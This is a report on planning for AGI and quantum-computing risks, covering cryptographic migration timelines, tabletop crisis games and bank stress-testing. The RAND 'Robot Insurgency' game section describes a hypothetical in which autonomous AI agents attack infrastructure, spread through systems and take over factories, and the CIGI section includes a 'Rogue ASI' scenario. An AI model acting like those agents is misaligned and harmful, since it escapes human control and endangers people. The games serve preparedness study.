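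The US National Security Agency calls this risk "Trust Now, Forge Later", according to Eurasia Review's *The Next Surprise Attack May Arrive With A Valid Signature*. In the article's scenario, a port installs a hostile software update because the update has a valid signature, while allied commanders receive conflicting reports that all pass authentication.

Work on signatures has nevertheless started later. Patton and Schwabe (2025), two engineers at the internet company Cloudflare, report in *Prepping for post-quantum* that post-quantum encryption already protected over 35 per cent of the non-automated web traffic the company handled, while its major push on authentication was only beginning. It was right to start with encryption because eavesdroppers can copy data now and decrypt it later. But the bank shouldn't assume that a seven-year estimate for encryption also holds for signatures,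 which depend on certificates that many other organisations issue and check.

### What experts say about the date

The Global Risk Institute has surveyed experts about this event since 2019. The seventh and newest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, March 2026), reports answers from 26 people. On average, they gave a 28 to 49 per cent chance of a quantum computer that can break encryption within 10 years, and a 51 to 70 per cent chance within 15. Interpolating linearly gives about 37 to 57 per cent at 12 years, so the 12 years in the worked example is close to the survey's median.

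| Machine arrives in | Chance it exists by then | Ten-year secrets | Login signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 28–49% | Exposed by 7 years | Safe by 3 years |
| 12 years | About 37–57% | Exposed by 5 years | Safe by 5 years |
| 15 years | 51–70% | Exposed by 2 years | Safe by 8 years |

The secrets that the bank must keep for ten years are exposed if a quantum computer that can break encryption arrives within the next 17 years, which these experts consider more likely than not. The bank's login signatures are exposed only if the computer arrives within seven years, and the chance of that must be lower than the experts' estimate for arrival within ten years.

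According to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, the ranges run from the average of a pessimistic reading of the experts' answers to the average of an optimistic reading of the same answers, so they are not margins of error. The experts disagree more than the averages show. Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* reports that half of them put the ten-year chance at roughly 50 per cent or higher. If the overall average is near the middle of the range, about 38 per cent, the other half must average 27 per cent or less.

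The newest ten-year figures are the highest in the series, but the panel has changed. Mosca and Piani surveyed 32 experts for the 2024 edition, so losing a few sceptics would raise the average without anyone changing their mind. Mosca and Piani also work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products, as Global Risk Institute discloses in that edition. This conflict of interest is a reason to look for a second opinion, though it doesn't make the experts' answers wrong.

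In an October 2026 report quoted by The National, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said experts see a low probability that a quantum computer will be able to break encryption within ten years. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*, most industry experts still expect such a machine eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and some predict it will take 10 to 20 years.

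The assessment doesn't put a number on "low", and a 28 per cent chance would hardly count as low for a risk such as a loan default. The assessment is also older than its publication date suggests. According to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*, GAO published an edited version of a confidential report completed a year earlier, and the audit covered February 2024 to September 2025. The survey is the better source for a ten-year probability because it is newer and defines the event, but its panel of 26 is too small for a precise estimate.

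### Smaller machines for the same attack

GAO says the dates vary widely because nobody knows how fast the number of qubits will grow or how many an attack will need. quantum.security mentions estimates by the researcher Craig Gidney that breaking RSA would take fewer than a million qubits. Today's largest machines have about 1,200, according to *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, a foresight paper from ESPAS, a joint project of the EU institutions. Going from 1,200 to a million requires nearly ten doublings. That would take about ten years at one doubling a year, or nearly twenty at one every two years, even if the quality of the qubits keeps pace.

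The requirement has been falling too. To break an elliptic-curve key, a quantum computer mostly repeats one operation, called point addition. Designers score a circuit for it by multiplying the number of logical qubits (reliable qubits, each built from many unreliable physical ones) by the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that take up much of the running time. In March 2026, Google published estimates along with software for checking other people's circuits, and the company Eigen Labs used it to run a public contest. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that entrants cut the score by 86 per cent in about two months, to less than half of Google's figure.

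Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company StarkWare took part, told The Block that every timeline now "needs to be cut too". Timelines should get shorter, but halving the requirement doesn't halve the wait. It saves one doubling of the hardware, or two years if machines double in size every two years, whether the original date was 2032 or 2045. Some of the gain also shortens the running time without making the machine smaller. The contest's circuits are not a complete attack and don't allow for error correction.

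Hardware forecasts can be just as confusing. ESPAS expects that engineers could build a machine with 1,000 fully error-corrected logical qubits by 2030, which is close to the 1,151 that the contest's circuit needs. In the same paper, ESPAS considers a universal quantum computer likely only by 2040 to 2045. A bank would write a very different scenario depending on which forecast it used.

### The official deadlines

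Governments have set migration dates without waiting for experts to agree. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, covers the most important civilian federal systems. It sets one deadline for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a symmetric key, and a later one for signatures. techUK's *UK post-quantum cryptography* compares the timetables and notes which are binding.

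| | Planning | Priority systems | Other systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2035 | Advice to all organisations |
| EU | Roadmaps and first steps by end of 2026 | High-risk uses in critical infrastructure by 2030 | Medium-risk uses by 2035 | Coordinated plan for member states |
| US | Agency plans due October 2026 | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | By 2035 | Binding on civilian federal agencies |

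The American order doesn't apply to banks in general, but it calls for regulators to propose a rule that would require covered government contractors to meet federal cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. A bank that sells services to the US government may therefore face an earlier deadline than its competitors. NCSC also expects international banks to start sooner than most other sectors.

By Mosca's inequality, the bank in the worked example would still have exposed data even if it met the deadlines. The UK's priority date of January 2031 is four years from the end of 2026, and 10 + 4 = 14, which exceeds 12 by two years. For systems migrated at the end of 2035, the sum is 10 + 9 = 19, and the exposure is seven years. The dates are a compromise between the threat and what organisations can manage, and the bank has to work out for itself which data can't wait.

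Many organisations may miss them anyway. Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* reports that only one of 24 major federal agencies had a complete, prioritised inventory of its vulnerable systems, and none had tested post-quantum cryptography in its own environment. The audit predates the executive order, so some agencies may have improved since. In a techUK webinar poll, 73 per cent of attendees knew about the problem but had no formal plan, and such attendees are probably better informed than most.

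### From a scenario to a project plan

A bank can turn the quantum scenario into a list of tasks. NCSC tells organisations to find every system that depends on public-key cryptography, record how long its data must stay secret, and then decide whether to upgrade, move, retire or tolerate the system. Each task can have an owner, a supplier, a budget and a date, and most would be the same whether a quantum computer able to break encryption arrived in 2034 or 2044. The AGI scenario gives the bank no such list, because it can't buy a product that keeps its borrowers employed and no government has set a deadline for preparing its mortgages.

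The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because a state that built a quantum computer able to break encryption could keep it secret, and would have good reason to. The transition may also be spread over several years. A machine that needed a month to break each key would not meet the survey's definition, but it could still forge a valuable signature.

A more serious doubt concerns the main replacement standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on structured lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that pose problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found on the mathematics behind both. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that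 the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. It beats earlier attacks only on versions of the problem much larger than any in use.

Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the panel, says in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough. He works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, but Anthropic also found no practical threat. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expects others to improve the attack soon. The panel recommends continuing the migration, because a far smaller quantum computer could break existing systems.

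The usual advice is to design systems so that the bank can swap algorithms quickly. That protects future traffic and most signatures, but not data that someone copied before the flaw came to light. Only a hybrid protects that data, because it combines methods based on different mathematics and an attacker must break them all. The bank has to install it before the data is copied. The panel recommends hybrids too, and wants the US standards agency to approve a wider choice of methods.

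### Whether the AI and quantum dates are independent

In October 2026 Anthropic published another result, about the size of the quantum computer an attack needs. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes how researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the quantum company QuEra gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 specifications for eight circuits. Claude wrote each design as a program, a separate program checked and scored it, and Claude used the score to try again. In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's designs used fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones.

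Point addition was one of the tasks. Circuits for it have to undo their intermediate steps to free up qubits, which normally means storing a record of those steps. After 53 hours and a few prompts from people to think more broadly, Claude found a way to reconstruct part of the record instead. Anthropic reported that the new circuit used 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier design, but 12 per cent more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that the earlier design had saved qubits by using more gates. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* gives the figures for that design, by Luo and colleagues, and for a rival design by Schrottenloher.

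| Circuit for point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58.3 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |
| Public contest | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.5 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |

By the combined score, Claude's circuit is about 16 times better than Luo's but worse than the other two, although the teams may not have counted resources in the same way. Nobody has run the circuit on quantum hardware, and the study has not passed peer review. The study is fair evidence that AI can now contribute to this kind of design work, but it does little to show that AI has already moved the date by years.

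AI might shorten z by bringing the quantum computer closer, and it might shorten the migration time, y, by finding and rewriting old cryptography in the bank's software. It can't shorten x, the 10 years for which a customer's records stay sensitive. If AI cuts z from 12 years to 8 and y from 7 to 5, the exposure is 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 years. That is two years more than before, because z fell by four years and y by only two.

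AI might break some current cryptography without a quantum computer. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency issued an advisory that, according to NCSC, discussed a threat to certain cryptographic systems now in use. The British government said that recent advances in AI could seriously threaten encryption but that the risk was not immediate or widespread, according to UA.News' *Britain plans post-quantum cryptography transition by 2035*. If ordinary computers could break this cryptography, z would no longer depend on qubits, and the bank would need to finish the same migration sooner.

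Quantum computing's influence on AI looks weaker than AI's influence on quantum computing. ESPAS expects quantum computing to make AI models much more powerful, but it dates a universal quantum computer to 2040 to 2045. That is later than most of the AGI dates it mentions, which range from two or three years away to a decade or more. If AGI comes first, the quantum date needs revising, because it is based on people doing most of the research.

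Treating the two dates as independent therefore misstates the chance of facing both events together. Suppose AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and the quantum computer 38 per cent. Now suppose the quantum chance is 50 per cent with AGI and 26 per cent without it, which still averages 38. (Apart from the 38, these figures are invented.)

| By 2036 | If independent | If linked |
|---|---|---|
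| Both | 19% | 25% |
| AGI only | 31% | 25% |
| Quantum computer only | 19% | 13% |
| Neither | 31% | 37% |

The link makes it more likely that both arrive early and also that neither does. We can only guess how strong it is, and it could reverse for a time if AI companies drew money and engineers away from quantum hardware. Even if AI designs better circuits, someone still has to build and cool the machine. That is reason enough to reject the panel member's earlier claim that AGI can't exist without a quantum computer, and to keep both combinations in the set.

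The case in which both events happen deserves its own stress test, because the bank's office loans and mortgages would be losing money in the same years that its migration budget has to grow. A board looking for savings may well cut the migration project, because nobody can see its benefits.

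## Games in which officials and executives act out an AGI crisis

In a tabletop game, a bank's board members decide for themselves whether to cut the migration budget in a downturn, and someone records what they choose and why. They have too little information and not much time, and they can't skip the hard decisions as a reader could, because their colleagues are waiting for an answer. A written scenario can't show whether a board would really make that cut, because the writer decides what the board does.

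### Two hours with a rogue AI

RAND's games about AGI, run on its Infinite Potential platform, follow an older RAND method called "Day After", in which players face a crisis and say how they would respond. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe one of these games in detail in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect the US government to set much of its AGI policy in response to crises rather than in advance, and they use games to find out what the government would need in a crisis.

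Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players don't have to prepare. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology much as they are today except where the scenario changes them.

In the first of two turns, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players and takes questions. The players then discuss options drawn up by their fictional staff and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through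 computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The players advise the president again and reconsider their earlier advice. In some games they also work backwards to ask what could have prevented the crisis.

In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they favoured a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government could hardly do both at once, and a wrong guess would make the right response harder. The players also found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

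A notetaker records the issues players argue about, the capabilities they wish they had and the playbooks they ask for (written plans for who does what in a given kind of crisis). RAND analysts who watched the games then compare notes from several runs and list what came up. The notes include needs that players only implied, so recording them takes some judgement. If a player asks whether anyone can switch off the robots, an analyst could record a missing capability, a missing plan or a gap in the player's knowledge.

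The format also limits how deep a discussion can go. Two hours split among 16 players gives each at most seven and a half minutes to speak, and less if there are briefings. The players may discover that nobody knows who can order a shutdown, but they won't have time to work out how to carry one out.

### Several series that overlap

RAND groups its games into series and reports on each separately. One report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, covers 26 games about economic crises, business and civil society. The players included former officials, executives, civil-society leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness.

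RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about domestic unrest, played by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. RAND has also reported on 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios, and on a different set of 26 games that used five scenarios.

| Series | Games | Period | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
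| Economic and business | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |
| European | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Any, if European in setting or location |
| Domestic unrest | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |
| Mixed | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; European Energy; three others |

The games in the table add up to 76, but RAND may have counted some of them more than once. For example, a Business and Civil Society game from November 2025 would fit both sets of 26, and if it took place in Brussels, it would also fit the European series. The true number could be as low as 37. The economic and unrest series used different scenarios, so their 33 games are all separate. The mixed series adds at least four more, one for each of its other scenarios. The European series may add none, since all its games could already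 be in the other series.

Totals for the whole programme don't show how many different people have played, because anyone who played twice is counted twice. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by October 2025, which is about 13 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds".

### What the players asked for

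In nearly every game in the economic series, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They wanted the government to monitor the labour market in real time and to have emergency fiscal tools that legislators had approved in advance. For example, a parliament could vote now to extend unemployment pay automatically if AI displaced 3 per cent of workers within six months (an invented threshold). Someone would still have to decide which job losses AI had caused, which is difficult even with good data.

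The players also noticed that such a crisis would shrink the government's income just as it needed to spend more. Suppose taxes on wages provide 60 per cent of revenue. If total wages fall by a fifth and other taxes bring in the same as before, revenue falls by 12 per cent while more people claim benefits. Taxes on AI companies' profits could fill some of the gap, but only if the companies couldn't move those profits abroad, so the players wanted countries to coordinate their taxes on AI. A bank that assumes the state will support its unemployed borrowers should check whether the state could afford to.

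Players wanted the government to be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems itself instead of relying on AI companies' reports. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which the same need came up. In the game, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for immediate support. According to Girven, the need for credible technical verification was one of the themes of the game's six runs. Without an agreed test for AGI, officials would have to decide whether to back the company before they knew whether its claim was true.

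Players in the economic games asked for playbooks on relations with dominant AI companies, covering everything from routine information sharing to emergency intervention. They had less success with rivalry between the United States and China. Faster adoption of AI might worsen unrest at home, but slower adoption might mean losing ground to China, and players found no easy way to avoid both risks.

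In the unrest games, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was behind events in time to respond. They saw that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication from federal agencies. They asked for a designated lead whenever a campaign crossed state lines.

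### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes more of a discussion than a game. The organisers sent out a background paper beforehand, and groups worked through its scenarios. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a remark came from an intelligence official or an industry representative.

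The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: which of five paths AI capabilities follow to 2030, whether people can control the systems, and whether there are many leading developers, two or one. From the 30 possible combinations, they chose five. Three of these involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario for 2030 | Most advanced AI | Who controls it | Main danger |
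|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Its users | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly its users | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose influence |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Two or more companies or states | War |
| Hyperpower | ASI | One company or state | Tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Nobody | Human extinction |

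Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios, which they considered more challenging and more neglected. They left out a scenario in which AI reaches AGI but not superintelligence by 2030, because they expected superintelligence to follow AGI almost immediately. Their set therefore doesn't include the bank's scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2030 and clients spend a decade adopting it. The Hypercompetition and Hyperpower scenarios depend on people controlling a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call this highly unrealistic by 2030, but they included both scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

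The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that, given the stakes, having no plans would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5 per cent. That figure is hypothetical, and the argument doesn't rely on the discussions in Ottawa. It assumes that the chance isn't negligible, which participants couldn't establish by spending a day discussing scenarios the organisers had already chosen.

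The groups' discussions are more informative. The group that discussed AI Stall concluded that wider adoption would transform national security even if the technology barely improved. For the bank, this means a halt in AI progress wouldn't necessarily protect its borrowers' jobs. Another group considered a superintelligence under American control. Some members thought it might solve the world's problems, others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, and several feared that a rival would launch a nuclear strike before the gap grew too wide. The group that considered the same technology under Chinese control identified no benefits, and some members said it would mean the end of the world. They explained that China was authoritarian and the United States an ally. A group of Chinese officials would presumably have seen the two cases differently.

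Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Usually a government would carry out the first kind and only prepare the second, but they suggest that it may have to implement both as soon as possible. Some bets conflict, however. The bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one of the bets for Precarious Precipice is an international limit on how far societies automate. A government can draft both policies in advance, but it will eventually have to choose between them.

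### What a game is evidence of

RAND's games may reveal weaknesses in preparations for an AGI crisis, but they don't show how likely one is, because the designers assume the crisis. RAND doesn't claim otherwise. Smith and colleagues chose a rogue AI because people often describe the potential harm as very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how such a loss of control might happen. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* treats AI that matches or exceeds people as a technically credible possibility with an uncertain date, and RAND notes that its researchers didn't try to guess whether AGI was years or decades away.

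These games can still show where authority is unclear. If players can't agree who has the authority to disconnect a power company from the internet, someone can look up the law the next day. A bank that plays through a wave of mortgage defaults may find that none of its players knows whether the head of lending can suspend repossessions without the board. The bank would need to know that in an ordinary recession too, so it has reason to settle the question however unlikely AGI may be.

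A plan may exist even if a player doesn't know about it, so the choice of players matters. Smith and colleagues list who took part in the four games about the rogue AI.

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

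Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials played in the same game. Many of the players who indicated that the United States had no plan for shutting down compromised systems may not have been in a position to know. The fourth game is the best evidence on that point, but Smith and colleagues report only how many games an issue came up in, not which ones. Players also heard and influenced one another, so for many purposes the sample size is four games rather than 50 people.

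Players' conclusions are even weaker evidence about people outside the game. In the unrest games, players concluded that hostile propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. They may be right, but the designers had decided that the propaganda would work, so the players were explaining a fictional success. A survey of the public or an experiment with them would be a better test.

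The designers also influence what players ask for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Those players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Players who faced an anonymous cyberattack wanted to know who was behind it, and players who faced mass unemployment wanted to monitor the labour market. People surprised by a crisis tend to ask for earlier warning of that crisis. Their requests can't show which kind of warning deserves funding, because each group saw only the disaster the designers had picked.

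Running more games doesn't remove this influence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on what facilitators saw in 43 runs of another game, Intelligence Rising, over four years. It reports that AI races were repeatedly destabilising and that international cooperation was repeatedly crucial. A pattern that recurs across so many runs isn't a fluke of one group of players, but it could still come from the rules of the game, and the paper presents its findings as applying to a simulated environment.

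Varying the game on purpose would be more informative. Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, and they propose giving future players some of the things earlier players lacked, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If those players still couldn't agree on a response, faster identification would look less valuable than the first four groups supposed. A bank could run a similar test by giving only half its groups a playbook and comparing their decisions.

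It is harder to tell whether the games have changed anything. Smith and colleagues name no institution that changed its plans afterwards, and their next steps are more games and analysis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't name one either, although the office that serves Canada's cabinet co-hosted the workshop. Governments keep many crisis plans secret, and an official who rewrites a procedure after a game has little reason to credit the game, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the games had no effect. A bank can learn more about its own game by recording every gap the players find, assigning someone to fix each one, and checking six months later how many are closed.

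## How risk officers turn scenarios into decisions

A chief risk officer who has a written scenario of AGI by 2030 and a list of gaps from a game still has nothing that a board can approve. The directors will want to know how much the bank could lose, how much it would cost to reduce that loss and who would do the work. Companies usually keep this information in a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its causes, its possible cost, the measures against it and the person responsible. "Office tenants leave when their leases end" is a better entry than "AGI" because the head of commercial lending can manage it, while nobody at the bank can manage AGI.

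### From a story to a risk register

The risk officer begins by listing the bank's exposures, meaning everything it owns, earns or depends on that the scenario could damage. She then traces how AGI would reach each one and names an owner. (All the figures for this bank are invented.)

| Exposure | How AGI could reach it | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Office loans, £500 million | Law and accountancy firms give up space, and their landlords default | Head of commercial lending |
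| Mortgages, £2 billion | Well-paid borrowers lose their jobs | Head of retail lending |
| Revenue | Customers' AI agents move savings to whichever bank pays most | Treasurer |
| Staff | The bank dismisses experienced lenders before AI can replace them | Head of personnel |
| Suppliers | The bank's only AI supplier suspends its service | Head of operations |
| Systems | Criminals find flaws faster than the bank can repair them | Head of security |

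An insurer would add claims to the list. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) names sources including data centres, biased or faulty algorithms, intellectual property disputes and business interruption without physical damage. It also warns of accumulation risk, because many companies rely on the same few cloud and AI providers. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies for £200,000 each against AI failures, and each has a 1 per cent chance of claiming in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims a year, costing £1 million. If the claims all arise together when a shared provider fails, one year in a hundred, the average cost is still £1 million a year, but the year of the failure costs £100 million.

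FERMA recommends bowtie analysis for tracing causes and effects. A team writes an event in the centre of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds measures to prevent the causes and recover from the consequences. If the event is the suspension of the bank's AI service, the causes might include a cyberattack or a government order, and a second supplier would help in either case. The consequences are that loan applications pile up and fraud checks stop. The bank can recover only if some of its staff still know how to do those checks by hand, so the head of operations has a stake in which staff the head of personnel dismisses.

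The risk officer can then estimate losses. The loss on loans is the amount lent, times the share that defaults, times the share of each defaulted loan that the bank never recovers. She makes this estimate for two speeds of AI progress and counts only losses beyond those of an ordinary year.

| £ million | Continued progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Office loans | 500 × 8% × 30% = 12 | 500 × 20% × 40% = 40 |
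| Mortgages | 2,000 × 1% × 20% = 4 | 2,000 × 3% × 20% = 12 |
| Suppliers and systems | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 60 |

The percentages are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. The bank has records of earlier property slumps and recessions, but many borrowers in those recessions eventually found similar work and resumed their payments, which may not happen if AI has taken over their occupation. The register should therefore show a range, along with the assumption that affects it most, which here is the share of office landlords who default.

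### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

To run a stress test, the risk officer has to turn the scenario into numbers. *Beyond the single bank* (Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw, 2025), an overview of the EU-wide bank test, describes the scenarios as hypothetical but plausible paths for economic and financial variables, severe enough to matter. The bank therefore needs figures for office values, unemployment and interest rates in each year of the test.

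Suppose the bank has £240 million of capital and its supervisor requires at least £200 million. If it had done nothing to prepare, rapid progress would cost it £60 million and leave it £20 million short. (This ignores profits, which would absorb part of the loss.)

The usual format of bank stress tests suits AGI poorly in some respects. The 2025 EU-wide test covered three years, and a test of that length starting at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2029, before AGI arrived in a scenario dated 2030. The bank therefore has to assume that AGI arrives at the start of the test, as it would assume for a recession.

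The EU-wide test also holds each bank's balance sheet constant, so a bank can't improve its result by selling loans. *Simulating dynamic balance sheet reactions and macroprudential policy* (Couaillier, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) found that letting banks adjust improved their capital ratios only slightly. When many banks cut lending at once, they deepen the downturn and add to everyone's losses. A bank that plans to sell its office loans once AGI arrives should expect its competitors to be selling too.

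A reverse stress test starts from failure and asks what would cause it. This bank fails its capital requirement if it loses more than £40 million. Let d be the share of office loans that default and m the extra share of mortgages, with the same recovery rates as under rapid progress. Ignoring other losses, the bank fails if

200d + 400m > 40, or d + 2m > 20%

Defaults on just over 20 per cent of its office loans alone would be enough, as would defaults on just over 10 per cent of its mortgages alone, or on slightly more than 14 per cent of the office loans together with 3 per cent of the mortgages. The risk officer then asks what could cause each combination. Rapid adoption of AGI by firms could, and so could a long recession with high interest rates. If the recession alone justifies lending less against offices, the board can agree to do so without agreeing about AGI. The reverse test also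 did not require a date or probability for AGI.

The method works for operations too. The team could start by supposing that customers can't make payments for three days, and might discover that one company hosts both the payment system and its backup. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, found a similar weakness when it reviewed how they use AI. Some depended heavily on a single provider for several AI uses and had gaps in their contingency plans.

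### Acting now, acting in stages or waiting

The bank can now compare its options. Acting now costs £10 million and means shortening new office loans, tightening mortgage limits and hiring a second AI supplier. This prevents all the extra losses in the continued-progress scenario and all but £5 million of them in the rapid-progress scenario.

Acting in stages means spending £4 million on data and preparation, then another £8 million if a trigger shows that AI is still advancing. Under rapid progress, £10 million of losses occur before the second stage takes effect, so the total cost is £22 million (4 + 8 + 10). Waiting costs nothing unless the losses occur.

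| £ million | Slow | Continued | Rapid | Worst loss | Worst regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 15 | **15** | 10 | 10.05 |
| Act in stages | 4 | 12 | 22 | 22 | **7** | 4.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 45 | **2.4** |

The best action is different in each of the last three columns. A board that wants to minimise its worst possible loss acts now, because that limits its loss to £15 million.

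Regret is an action's cost in a scenario minus the cost of the best action in that scenario. Under rapid progress, acting in stages costs £22 million and acting now costs £15 million, so the regret of acting in stages is £7 million. That is the largest regret for acting in stages in any scenario, compared with £10 million for acting now and £45 million for waiting.

Calculating the expected loss requires probabilities. If the chances of slow, continued and rapid progress are 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 60 = 2.4, the lowest of the three options. Whether anyone can justify such figures is disputed, but the board can ask how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If the chance of rapid progress were 7 per cent and that of slow progress 84 per cent, acting in stages would have a slightly lower expected loss than waiting.

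Waiting is also the only action that can take the bank below its minimum capital requirement. Acting in stages would cost an average of £2.5 million more than waiting, but would avoid a 1 per cent chance of a breach. Many boards would accept this cost, and a supervisor would probably want them to.

The results depend on what the risk officer put in the table. She assumed that slow progress costs an unprepared bank nothing. Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank of Australia has warned that lenders and investors could lose money if AI investments earn less than expected. AI companies increasingly borrow to build data centres, often through separate companies, which keeps the debt off the AI companies' balance sheets. A bank might therefore be more exposed than its list of borrowers suggests.

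Suppose this bank has also lent £100 million against data centres, and under slow progress half of those loans default and the bank recovers half of what they owed. That adds £25 million to every figure in the "slow" column. The worst losses become 35, 29 and 60, so the cautious board now acts in stages instead of at once. The regrets don't change, because the extra loss is the same for all three actions.

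Regret has its own weakness, because an option nobody chooses can change the result. If the original table had a fourth option, selling all the office loans immediately, with costs of 30, 30 and 5, the best result under rapid progress would be £5 million. The worst regret from acting in stages would then rise from 7 to 17. Acting now would stay at 10 and win, even though the board has rejected the new option and neither acting now nor acting in stages has changed. A risk officer could therefore get a preferred answer by choosing which options to list.

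### Actions that pay in every scenario

None of the three actions is cheapest in every column. To be worth taking in every scenario, an action must save more than it costs even if AI progress is slow. Recording each mortgage borrower's occupation might qualify, if it costs little and helps the bank predict ordinary defaults. Practising how to restore the bank's systems from backups might also qualify, because it would help after any cyberattack. Acting now doesn't qualify because it costs £10 million and prevents nothing if progress is slow.

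Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prioritize investments of this kind, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions for the US government. Both sources concern public policy, and neither shows that a bank has chosen its investments this way.

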